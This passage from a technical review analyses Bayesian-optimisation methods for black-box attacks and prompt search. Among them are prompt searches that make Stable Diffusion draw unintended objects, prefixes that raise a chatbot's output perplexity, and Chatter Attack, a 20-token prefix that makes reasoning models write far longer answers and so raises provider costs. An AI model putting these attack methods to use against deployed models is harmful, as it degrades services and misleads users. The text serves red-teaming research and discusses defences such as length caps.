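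They also changed the surrogate to an approximate Gaussian process, which could handle thousands of records, and placed a small neural network in front of its kernel. The network's three layers have 256, 128 and 64 nodes, so the kernel compares 64 learned numbers instead of 3,072 raw ones. In principle, the network can learn to ignore movements that leave the prompt unchanged.

### The comparison with Square Attack

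The other search method was Square Attack, a random search from work on images that recolours square patches. Embeddings have no such patches, so Maus and colleagues' version changes a random tenth of the embedding's numbers. It tries several such changes and keeps the best one if it improves on the current point. The changes become larger when the last candidates all scored alike, which should help the search leave a flat region.

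Each search was for prompts that make Stable Diffusion draw one class of object from ImageNet, and the image classifier ResNet18 evaluated the results. A search could test up to 5,000 prompts but stopped early after 1,000 without progress. At five images per prompt, a full search generates 25,000 images.

Maus and colleagues measured success in two ways. On the majority measure, a prompt succeeds if the target is the classifier's most probable class for at least three of five images. On the baseline measure, it succeeds if its loss is lower than that of two plain prompts, the class name and "a picture of a" followed by the class name.

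Maus and colleagues tested the search on three tasks. The first allowed every token and used 400 classes whose names are single tokens. The second banned tokens related to the target and used 12 of those classes. In the third, the search put its four tokens in front of the fixed text "a picture of a dog", "a picture of a mountain" or "a picture of the ocean". This task was harder, so they raised the budget to 10,000 prompts and stopped early after 3,000 without progress. They also tested broader classes, such as "wolf", which covers several ImageNet classes, using 150 in the first task and 20 in the second.

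| Success rate | TuRBO, single classes | Square Attack, single classes | TuRBO, broader classes | Square Attack, broader classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any token, majority | 18.5% | 1.5% | 42.0% | 12.7% |
| Any token, baseline | 36.8% | 13.5% | 61.3% | 23.3% |
| Any token, both measures | 10.5% | 0.0% | 36.0% | 7.3% |
| Related tokens banned, majority | 58.3% | 8.3% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Related tokens banned, baseline | 83.3% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
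| Related tokens banned, both measures | 50.0% | 8.3% | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| Tokens before a fixed text, majority | 25.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% | 0.0% |

TuRBO did better than Square Attack in every row. (One of Square Attack's figures must be wrong, because a method that never succeeded on the majority measure cannot have succeeded on both measures 10.0% of the time.)

With any token allowed, TuRBO met both measures for 42 of the 400 single classes, and Square Attack met them for none. But "violin" was a permitted token, so a person who wanted a picture of a violin could simply type it. TuRBO beat the two plain prompts, which name the object, for only 36.8% of the classes, and for the rest it found nothing better after thousands of queries.

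To rule out such easy answers in the second task, Maus and colleagues tested all 50,000 tokens one by one and banned those that gave the target class a log probability above −3, or a probability of about 5%. Preparing the ban for each class took ten times as many prompts as the search itself was allowed, so they limited the task to a few classes.

TuRBO's success rate on both measures was 50.0% with the ban and 10.5% without it, but this does not mean that the ban made the task easier. Maus and colleagues drew the 12 classes from those on which the unrestricted search had already reached majority success. TuRBO had 74 such successes and Square Attack had six, so most of the 12 classes probably suited TuRBO. The result also rests on only six successes against one.

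The ban did not remove every related word. A prompt that turned a picture of the ocean into aircraft contained an abbreviation for the Second World War, which is obviously connected with warplanes but was allowed because it did not produce aircraft by itself. By contrast, one successful prompt for lizards combined the names of a US state, a chemical element and a hotel chain with a fragment of a word, and none of these tokens produced a lizard by itself.

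The third task is the clearest evidence of a fault in the victim model, because the fixed text describes something other than the target class. In one example, putting a few unrelated tokens before "a picture of a mountain" made Stable Diffusion draw dogs. TuRBO succeeded in 25.0% of these searches for single classes, and Square Attack succeeded in none. If Maus and colleagues combined all 12 classes with all three texts, TuRBO's rate corresponds to nine successes in 36 searches.

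TuRBO beat one form of random search in these results, but that search lacked the square patches that suit images, so it may not have been a strong baseline. A random search that swapped whole tokens would avoid the flat regions, but the image experiments did not include one. They also did not include a human check of the classifier's labels, so some successes may be images that ResNet18 misclassified.

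### Raising the perplexity of a chatbot's output

Maus and colleagues included a simpler baseline in a test on text. They attacked Vicuna 13B, an open chatbot, by putting six tokens before an ordinary request such as "Explain list comprehension in Python." The embeddings came from a very small version of BERT that uses 128 numbers per token, so the search space had 6 × 128 = 768 dimensions.

The search aimed to raise the perplexity of the chatbot's reply, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, here GPT-2. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote five replies of up to 50 tokens, and the score was the average perplexity of the middle three. Dropping the highest and lowest keeps one extreme reply from dominating the score. Each search could try up to 5,000 prompts but stopped early after 2,000 without progress.

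Maus and colleagues compared TuRBO, Square Attack and a search that drew tokens at random, using 20 random seeds for each request. They report that their methods often raised perplexity by an order of magnitude. However, the paper shows each method's results only as curves, without figures, so readers can't tell exactly how much the surrogate improved on random choice.

High perplexity does not always mean a bad reply. Several of the prompts made Vicuna answer in German, to which GPT-2 assigns low probability because its training text was almost entirely English. When the request was to improve the grammar of an English sentence, the German replies were fluent and kept its meaning, though the user would still be puzzled to get German. The search optimised the perplexity score from GPT-2, just as BRT optimised the score from its offensiveness classifier.

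The test also depends on a graded score. Maus and colleagues note that a binary objective might give too sparse a signal for their methods. The flat regions add to this difficulty, since even a graded score stays the same until at least one token changes.

### InstructZero: a language model in place of projection

Most later work on Bayesian prompt search, including InstructZero, its 2025 variant and the 2026 method ReElicit, aims to improve a model's answers rather than to attack it. These methods are relevant here because they offer other ways to represent a prompt for a surrogate.

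InstructZero searches over soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that a language model can take as input in place of words. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, describes how it works:

1. Pick a soft prompt, a list of ten numbers in Li's experiments, and use a fixed random matrix to expand it to the size of an open language model's embeddings.
2. Give the result to the open model together with a few worked examples of the task. The model writes an instruction in ordinary words.
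3. Give that instruction to the black-box model, and measure its accuracy on some test questions.
4. Fit a Gaussian process to the soft prompts and their scores, and pick the next soft prompt.

The open model converts numbers into text, as the projection does in Maus and colleagues' method. Its output is a readable instruction instead of a string of unrelated tokens, and the surrogate covers ten dimensions instead of 3,072. But different soft prompts can still produce the same instruction, or two with the same meaning, so the objective may still have flat regions.

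InstructZero's instruction-coupled kernel addresses this by comparing the instructions as well as the soft prompts:

k(pᵢ, pⱼ) = λ × l(pᵢ, pⱼ) + (1 − λ) × s(vᵢ, vⱼ)

Here l is the similarity of the two soft prompts, s is the similarity of the instructions vᵢ and vⱼ that they produced, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. If two soft prompts lie far apart (l = 0.1) but produce nearly the same instruction (s = 0.95), then λ = 0.5 gives a kernel value of 0.525, so a score for one now helps predict the score for the other. The same idea would work for token projection, where a kernel could compare the projected tokens and treat all points in one region as identical.

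InstructZero maximises the average score on one set of questions, and the instruction that scores best may do worse when the questions change. Li's variant, DRO-InstructZero, instead searches for the instruction with the best score under the least favourable mix of questions within a set distance of the original mix.

In the experiments, the search combines two tasks at a time. Suppose instruction A has predicted scores of 0.90 and 0.50 on the two tasks, and instruction B has 0.68 and 0.69. With equal weights, A averages 0.70 and B averages 0.685. If up to 0.1 of the weight can shift to the task where an instruction does worse, A falls to 0.66 and B only to 0.684, so the robust search ranks B higher.

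This raised mean accuracy across 32 tasks from 71.9% to 75.6%, improving 18 tasks, leaving eight unchanged and making six worse. The paper's abstract reports a much larger gain on rewriting informal sentences in a formal style, from 61.3% to between 85% and 90%. Its results section gives 63% and 68% for what appears to be the same task, so the average over all tasks is safer to rely on.

### Features elicited from a language model

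*Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) does not use a fixed embedding. Its method, ReElicit, improves system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a chatbot for all its conversations. ReElicit receives a single score for each prompt and is limited to 30 evaluations.

Lin and colleagues argue that ordinary text embeddings do not suit such a small budget, because a surrogate with thousands of dimensions can predict almost nothing from a handful of observations. The search would also need a way to turn the best embedding back into text. BRT avoids this problem because it only ranks and edits existing sentences. It also has many more observations to learn from.

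ReElicit asks a language model to define the dimensions:

1. The language model reads the prompts tried so far and their scores, and proposes a few features that might explain the differences. One might be how firmly a prompt fixes the format of the answer.
2. It rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature, without seeing the scores.
3. ReElicit repeats these two steps to get several sets of features, and keeps the set that best predicts scores held back from the surrogate.
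4. A Gaussian process fitted to the ratings then selects five promising combinations of feature values.
5. The language model writes a prompt for each combination, rates its own draft and revises it to bring the ratings closer to the target.
6. ReElicit evaluates the five prompts and starts again with the enlarged record.

Hiding the scores in the second step prevents the model from rating prompts highly just because they scored well. The fifth step, which replaces projection, is imprecise but can produce a whole paragraph instead of four tokens.

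Lin and colleagues also proved how an imperfect set of features limits the result. They assume an ideal set in which the score varies smoothly. If f is the true score, x* the best prompt and x the one that the search finds, then

f(x*) − f(x) ≤ δ + 2BLη

- δ is how far x falls short of the best score that the surrogate's features can represent.
- η is the largest distance between a prompt's actual features and its ideal ones.
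- B and L measure how sharply the score can change with the ideal features.

Better optimisation reduces only δ, while better features reduce η. A tester cannot calculate the bound for a real search because nobody knows the ideal features, but the bound explains why ReElicit keeps revising its features as scores arrive.

In the experiments, Llama 3.3 70B proposed features and wrote the prompts, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions. On ten benchmark tasks, ReElicit scored highest or statistically tied with the best method. It matched or beat the four other methods in 81% of comparisons on average. The next best method, OPRO, which shows a language model the earlier prompts and their scores, did so in 58%. The gain varied by task. ReElicit reached 76.8% accuracy on Boolean expressions, compared with 71.9% for the best alternative, but tied with an evolutionary method at 83.3%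 on school mathematics.

Lin and colleagues also tested ReElicit with feature values picked at random and everything else unchanged, a control missing from the evaluations of BBA and BRT. This change and skipping the revision of drafts hurt performance most. The surrogate's choices therefore contributed to the result, even with fewer than 30 observations.

Each of the 30 evaluations in the budget runs the model on 250 or 500 questions, so a full search needs between 7,500 and 15,000 answers, besides the calls to the larger model. A tester could use the same method to find failures by making the failure rate the score, but Lin and colleagues did not test this. They acknowledge that their optimiser, like any other, could be used for harmful goals.

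### Chatter Attack: prompts that make answers expensive

Recent black-box work on language models also uses random search guided by the model's own comparisons, or sampling from a generative model, as in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025). *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) returns to Bayesian optimisation to cause a different kind of failure, in which reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, produce far more text than a question needs. This raises the provider's costs and slows the service for other users.

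The attack puts a 20-token prefix before the question. Miao and colleagues' objective combines several measures of how strongly the prefix pushes the model towards doubting its own reasoning. They do not maximise the length of the answer directly, because it varies widely between runs. One version uses the model's gradients to find the prefix, and the other, Bayesian Prompt Optimization, queries the model instead.

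**The surrogate.** The Bayesian version fits a Gaussian process to the embeddings of the prefixes. Its kernel is

k(a, a′) = σ² (1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) exp(−√5 r)

where σ² is the variance before any query and r is the distance between the embeddings of prefixes a and a′, with a separate length-scale for each embedding feature. This is the Matérn-5/2 kernel, a standard choice for functions that are smooth but not perfectly so. The correlation is 1 at r = 0, about 0.83 at r = 0.5, 0.52 at r = 1 and 0.14 at r = 2.

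Maus and colleagues also measure distances between embeddings, but their search moves through points that don't correspond to any token. Miao and colleagues compare only the embeddings of actual tokens, so their surrogate has no flat regions. Their kernel also treats a swap between related tokens as a smaller change than a swap between unrelated ones, which BBA's kernel does not.

The drawback is that the search can no longer move smoothly towards a better value of the acquisition function. Instead, it uses gradients of the surrogate to suggest token swaps, then tries random replacements near the result. The acquisition function is the upper confidence bound, here the predicted mean plus twice the standard deviation.

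Miao and colleagues assume a restricted number of queries but give no total for the Bayesian version, so its efficiency is unknown. The search objective uses the model's next-token probabilities, so access to the text of its answers is not enough. One part of the objective needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but services that return probabilities usually give them only for the few most likely tokens.

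The main experiments covered three open reasoning models and 12 baselines, ranging from hand-written prompts to gradient-based attacks. The table shows the average answer length, in tokens, across 100 school mathematics questions from the GSM8K benchmark. R1-7b is a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | R1-7b | QwQ-32b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 424 | 991 | 253 |
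| Random search for longer answers | 475 | 914 | 372 |
| Prefixes revised by GPT-5-mini | 1,457 | 2,574 | 504 |
| Hand-written request for exhaustive detail | 884 | 2,634 | 1,055 |
| Chatter Attack, Bayesian | 7,847 | 3,150 | 1,183 |
| Chatter Attack, with gradients | 13,346 | 3,298 | 1,980 |

On R1-7b, the Bayesian version made answers 18.5 times as long, far more than any baseline did. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 67.6%, mainly because many answers reached the length limit before the model gave a result. On the other two models, the Bayesian version's lead over a hand-written request is small, and the confidence intervals overlap. On a second set of mathematics questions with QwQ-32b, an earlier gradient-based attack called Engorgio produced slightly longer answers (4,980 tokens against 4,812), which contradicts the paper's claim that the Bayesian version beat every baseline.

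The random search in the table optimised the length of the answer itself, so Miao and colleagues ran a separate comparison on R1-7b with random search using the Chatter objective. Random search reached 1,532 tokens, the Bayesian search without the random replacements reached 5,216, and the full version reached 7,847. Both the surrogate and the local search around its suggestions seem to matter. However, the comparison covers only one model and one dataset, and Miao and colleagues do not state whether the three methods used the same number of queries.

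The Bayesian version also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model with 1.6 trillion parameters, through its online service. Answers to the GSM8K questions grew from 240 tokens to 2,860. On three harder benchmarks, where normal answers are already long, they became 2.6 to 3.2 times as long. Miao and colleagues report no baselines for this model, so it is unclear whether a hand-written request would have done as well there too.

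A provider can reduce the damage without detecting the prefix, by capping the length of answers. In a simulated service where a tenth of the requests were attacks, an average of 17.4 requests ran at once, compared with 2.2 in normal use. Capping every answer at 8,192 tokens reduced this average to 6.2, but a lower cap would also cut off legitimate long answers.

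## How the methods choose the next query

The Blockwise Bayesian Attack (BBA) and Bayesian red teaming (BRT) both choose queries by expected improvement, while the Bayesian version of Chatter Attack uses the upper confidence bound. *Adaptive Acquisition Selection for Bayesian Optimization with Large Language Models* (Ngo, Phan-Trong and colleagues, 2026) defines these two rules and ten others, including probability of improvement and Thompson sampling. These rules can pick different texts when given the same surrogate and records.

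### Four rules applied to the same two texts

In the three-word example, the best text so far scores −0.8. The surrogate predicts a mean of −0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.44 for candidate A, and a mean of −1.40 with a standard deviation of 0.87 for candidate B.

**Probability of improvement** is the chance that a candidate's score exceeds a target τ, usually the best score so far:

PI(s) = Φ( (μ(s) − τ) / σ(s) )

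**Upper confidence bound** adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, with a larger exploration weight κ giving more credit for uncertainty:

UCB(s) = μ(s) + κ σ(s)

**Thompson sampling** draws one random score for every candidate from the surrogate's joint distribution and queries the candidate with the highest draw. Each candidate's chance of selection therefore equals its probability, under the surrogate, of having the highest score.

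| Rule | Candidate A | Candidate B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement over −0.8 | 0.120 | 0.125 | B |
| Probability of improvement over −0.8 | 0.39 | 0.24 | A |
| Upper confidence bound, κ = 1 | −0.48 | −0.53 | A |
| Upper confidence bound, κ = 2 | −0.05 | 0.33 | B |
| Thompson sampling, chance of selection | 0.69 | 0.31 | A, about two times in three |
| Probability of reaching L = 0 | 0.017 | 0.053 | B |

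Expected improvement equals the probability of improvement multiplied by the average size of an improvement when one occurs. This is 0.39 × 0.31 for A and 0.24 × 0.51 for B. B's expected improvement is slightly higher because its larger average improvement outweighs its lower probability of improvement.

Probability of improvement does not account for the size of the improvement, so it can favour changes that barely improve the score. A third candidate with a mean of −0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.01 would have an 84% chance of beating −0.8, far higher than for A or B, but its expected improvement would be only 0.011.

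With the upper confidence bound, the two candidates tie at κ ≈ 1.12, and larger values select B. Chatter Attack uses κ = 2, which would select B here.

### The best next step and the best chance of success

The last row of the table gives the chance that the next query makes L reach zero, which is the attacker's goal. The formula is the same as for probability of improvement, but with the target τ set to zero instead of the best score. The choice changes from A to B once τ rises above about −0.43.

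In the example, B has both the higher success probability and the higher expected improvement, but its lead in expected improvement is small. If the kernel factor for word 2 were 0.85, A would have the higher expected improvement, but its chance of reaching zero, and so fooling the classifier, would be 3.1%, compared with B's 5.3%.

An attacker with one query left should choose the candidate with the highest success probability. Earlier in the search, that probability is harder to rely on. For a candidate with a predicted mean of −5, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1 makes the calculated chance of success almost ten times as high. The surrogate's variances are rarely accurate to 10% after a few queries, so a ranking by success probability would mostly reflect estimation errors. Expected improvement over the best score so far is less sensitive to these errors because it depends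 on more likely outcomes. One reasonable compromise would be to use expected improvement at first and switch to success probability when the best score is close to zero or the budget is nearly spent.

Red teaming has a similar mismatch, because BRT's objective counts every positive test case equally. Suppose one question has a predicted score of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, giving it a 98% chance of a positive result. Another has a predicted score of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.40, giving it a 55% chance. If the diversity penalty is the same for both and the score to beat is zero, expected improvement is 0.10 for the first and 0.19 for the second, so BRT selects the second. That query may improve the surrogate more, but near the end of the budget few queries remain that could benefit.

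A tester can also add other preferences to the rule without extra queries, if a computer can calculate them from the text alone. BRT's diversity penalty is one example. In another test on the Empathetic Dialogues pool, Lee, Lee and colleagues added a preference for fluent questions, measured by perplexity under GPT-2. With a small weight on fluency, average perplexity fell from 133 to 94, while the success rate and diversity stayed about the same.

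### Finding the best candidate in a discrete space

Whichever acquisition function a method uses, it then looks for the candidate with the highest value. For numerical inputs, a program can follow the function's gradient. Texts and graphs do not allow this directly, so each method has its own way of listing or generating candidates.

None of this uses queries, because the surrogate runs on the searcher's own computer. It does take computing time, since each prediction from an exact Gaussian process with n records requires roughly n² operations.

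| Method | Candidates for the next query | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| BBA | Every one-word change to the best text, within the current block | Swaps that work only together |
| GRABNEL | Single edge flips proposed by a genetic algorithm | Good flips that the algorithm never generates |
| BRT | Every unused text in a pool, with greedy edits in one version | Texts far from anything in the pool |
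| TuRBO | Points in a box around the best point, projected to tokens | Better prompts outside the box |

When BBA changes one word in a 40-word block with four substitutes per word, it has 160 candidates, so it can evaluate all of them and find the exact maximum. With 320 records, this takes about 16 million operations, which is very little for a modern computer. BBA also skips texts it has already queried.

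This step finds the exact maximum only among texts one change away from the best one, so it cannot propose two swaps that work only together. A block of this size has 12,480 texts that differ from the best text in exactly two words. The surrogate could score those too, but this would take about 80 times the computation. Lee, Moon and colleagues did not test whether the wider search would save queries. It might not, because the surrogate's predictions are less certain for texts further from the best one.

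**A genetic algorithm on the surrogate.** The 741 possible flips of an average PROTEINS graph are few enough to check one by one, but a REDDIT-MULTI-5K graph of average size has about 129,000. Wan and colleagues considered generating random candidates and keeping the best, but this would ignore what earlier queries had shown. Their genetic algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the queried graphs with the highest attack scores in the current stage.
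2. Mutate each one by keeping one end of its flipped edge and moving the other end to a different node.
3. Rate the results with the acquisition function, keep the best and mutate them again.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, query the graph with the highest acquisition value seen so far.

The second step assumes that if flipping the edge between nodes u and v raised the attack score, flipping another edge at u or v probably will too. Genetic algorithms often need many rounds, but here the extra rounds add only computing time.

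Two mutations are enough to reach any pair of nodes, because each mutation can replace one node in the pair. But the algorithm may never reach a good flip between two unrelated nodes if it discards the intermediate flip for its low acquisition value. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best candidate, although a near-best one may be good enough when the surrogate's predictions are uncertain.

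The selection version of BRT uses its surrogate model to score every unused text in the pool before each batch of ten queries. This ensures that no text is skipped, but with the 116,000 texts of ConvAI2 and a budget of 20,000 queries, it takes more than 200 million surrogate evaluations, or over 10,000 per query.

The editing version searches more widely but less thoroughly. Because it replaces words one at a time, it can miss three replacements that are good only in combination. For long texts, it also considers only 20 randomly drawn words at each step. In a 50-word text, any given word has a 40% chance of being drawn at one step and a 78% chance of being drawn at least once in three, so the search sometimes misses the most important word. Most of the questions in the pools are too short for this to matter much.

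TuRBO can rate only a sample of the infinitely many points in a 3,072-dimensional box. Even 5,000 points would be fewer than two per dimension. Maus and colleagues began each search with 100 random points, which gave the surrogate very little data for a space of this size.

Because many points project to the same four tokens, a large sample may contain only a few different prompts. The search could project every point and remove duplicates before choosing, but that would not help once the box has shrunk so much that every point in it projects to the same prompt.

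BBA always searches exactly one change away, while TuRBO has the advantage of adjusting the size of its search area to its recent success. A text attack could do the same with Hamming distance, allowing two or three changes after a run of improvements and only one after a run of failures.

### Choosing several queries at once

BBA sends texts in batches of four, and BRT in batches of ten. Batches save time because the surrogate needs refitting only once per batch and the victim model can process several texts together. But the searcher chooses the later texts in a batch without knowing the results of the earlier ones.

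The simplest batch consists of the candidates with the highest acquisition values. These may be near-duplicates, in which case the first answer makes the others almost worthless. Both methods therefore use a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours varied sets. It rates a batch by the determinant of its table of predicted variances and covariances. For two candidates, this is

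determinant = variance₁ × variance₂ − covariance²

If both variances are 0.75 and the covariance is 0.25, the determinant is 0.5625 − 0.0625 = 0.50. If the covariance is 0.70, the determinant falls to about 0.07. Knowing one score then leaves little uncertainty about the other, so the rule avoids querying both.

The first text in the batch is the one with the highest acquisition value. Each later text is the one that increases the determinant most, which is also the one whose score would remain most uncertain if the searcher knew the scores of the texts already chosen. In the example, learning the first score would reduce the second candidate's variance from 0.75 to 0.67 when the covariance is 0.25, and to 0.10 when it is 0.70.

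The determinant is larger when variances are high and covariances are low. Candidate B from the three-word example changes the important third word. A text with a different substitute for that word also has a variance of 0.75, and its covariance with B is 0.25, so the pair's determinant is 0.50. Candidate A has zero covariance with B, but its variance is only 0.19, so the determinant for A and B is only 0.14. The rule would therefore select two substitutes for the important word before selecting one for the unimportant word.

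Both methods first shortlist candidates by acquisition value to keep poor ones out of the batch. BRT keeps the top 200 texts from a pool that may contain a million, so every text on its shortlist has a very high expected improvement. BBA keeps the top 100 one-word changes, and there may not be many more than that. With three substitutes per word, an 18-word film review has only 54 such changes, so the shortlist excludes none. A 39-word news item has about 117, so the shortlist excludes about 17.

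On short texts, expected improvement selects the first text in each of BBA's batches but has little influence on the other three. BBA uses the determinant to choose those, mainly for their uncertainty. It therefore explores much more than a search based purely on expected improvement would. The exploration is still informed, because variance is highest for untested swaps at positions with short length-scales, and every candidate stays within one change of the best text.

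### What the batch test found

Lee, Moon and colleagues compared these batches with choosing one text at a time and with taking the four texts that had the highest expected improvement. They used WordNet substitutes and left out post-optimisation. The table shows attack success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Dataset and victim model | One at a time | Top four | Determinantal batch |
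|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, BERT | 76.1% (126) | 75.9% (133) | 77.4% (124) |
| AG's News, LSTM | 73.5% (127) | 74.3% (127) | 83.2% (86) |
| Movie Review, BERT | 88.5% (26) | 87.1% (28) | 88.3% (25) |
| Movie Review, LSTM | 93.9% (18) | 93.6% (20) | 94.2% (17) |

The determinantal batch did better than the top four in every row, but the difference was large only for the LSTM on AG's News, where it succeeded on about 40 more of the 452 texts. The other differences were two to seven texts, which could be chance. Part of the drop from 127 queries to 86 comes from having fewer failed attacks, which run the longest.

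The greedy attack PWWS succeeded on 78.3% of the same texts against this victim model. With determinantal batches, BBA had a higher success rate than PWWS, but it would have had a lower one with either of the other two ways of choosing queries.

The batches also beat choosing one text at a time, which is surprising because the one-at-a-time method can use every result before making the next choice. The batches probably did better because they explored more. Expected improvement may have kept returning to a few swaps that a poorly fitted surrogate scored highly, while the batches made the attack try others. But this would not explain why the effect was large for the LSTM and almost absent for BERT on the same news items. Repeated runs with different random starting texts would show whether the gap is real.

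### The missing comparisons on text

The batch test comes closest to comparing acquisition functions in these text attacks. Lee, Moon and colleagues tried BBA only with expected improvement, and Lee, Lee and colleagues tested BRT with only one acquisition function and one way of forming batches. Maus and colleagues compared TuRBO with Square Attack, but the two differ in much more than how they choose queries.

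A proper test would keep the surrogate, the random starting texts, the candidate sets and the budget the same and change only the rule. For BBA, it could compare:

- expected improvement
- probability of improvement, with the target at the best score and at zero
- upper confidence bound, with several values of κ
- Thompson sampling
- the highest predicted mean, which does not explore at all
- the highest variance, which does nothing else
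- a random choice among the same candidates.

The last three rules are as important as the others. If choosing the highest predicted mean did as well as expected improvement, the surrogate's uncertainty estimates would add nothing. Choosing at random would test the method without a surrogate, which BBA's evaluation does not do. The comparison should use one query at a time, because BBA's batches would hide most of the differences between the rules. It would also need several runs per text.

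### Evidence from other tasks

Ngo and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on 50 problems, none of which involved text or attacks. Thirty were standard mathematical test functions, and 20 involved tuning the settings of machine-learning models. Each search had 50 evaluations after the starting points, or 100 if the problem had ten or more dimensions. They repeated every search ten times.

They measured the gap between the best value found so far and the true optimum, added it up over the whole search, and divided the total by the best method's total on the same problem. A method that came first on every problem would score 1.00.

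| Rule | Average relative loss |
|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 1.34 |
| Logarithm of expected improvement | 1.36 |
| Highest predicted mean | 1.42 |
| Probability of improvement | 1.53 |
| Upper confidence bound | 1.75 |
| Thompson sampling | 2.07 |
| Highest variance | 7.02 |
| Random choice among 12 rules at each step | 1.43 |
| Rule chosen by a language model at each step | 1.21 |

Expected improvement was the best fixed rule on average, which gives some support to its use in BBA and BRT. But its rank among 38 methods and variants ranged from first to 34th, depending on the problem. Choosing the query with the highest predicted mean did almost as well, so exploration contributed little on these problems within the short budgets.

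Choosing by variance alone was by far the worst rule in this comparison. The rule could query anywhere in the space, whereas BBA relies heavily on variance to choose its batches but stays within one change of the best text. The label-only attacks on images also chose by variance over a wide space, but only because their scores were uninformative.

LMABO, in the last row, uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose the rule before every evaluation. The model receives a summary of the search that includes the best value so far, the remaining budget and the surrogate's length-scales. LMABO's average loss was 9.7% lower than that of expected improvement. The model mostly chose expected improvement, its logarithmic version and Thompson sampling. It switched to exploration when progress stopped, and near the end of the budget it often chose the rule that picks the point with the highest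 predicted mean.

Simple imitations of this behaviour did not work as well. Picking at random among the three rules the model chose most often gave a loss of 1.42, and alternating between expected improvement and Thompson sampling gave losses between 1.50 and 1.62. Four earlier adaptive methods, which mostly favour rules that have done well so far, gave losses between 1.45 and 1.62. The approach also needs a capable enough language model. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, the loss was 1.48, worse than using expected improvement throughout.

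These results may not carry over to attacks on text. Methods score better on this measure if they get close to an optimum quickly, while an attack can stop as soon as L reaches zero. Doumont and colleagues used discrete problems, which would be closer to text, but they were comparing kernels. LMABO also adds about a second to each evaluation. That is negligible when an evaluation takes minutes, as in model tuning, but it could make an attack on a small local classifier many times slower.

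The finding about the budget is easier to apply. When Ngo and colleagues removed the number of remaining evaluations from the summary, LMABO's loss rose from 1.21 to 1.40, which is slightly worse than expected improvement alone. The expected improvement formula doesn't depend on how many queries are left, so BBA would rate a text the same with 100 queries remaining as with one. An attacker usually knows this number and could use it without a language model, for example by lowering κ in the upper confidence bound as the budget runs out.
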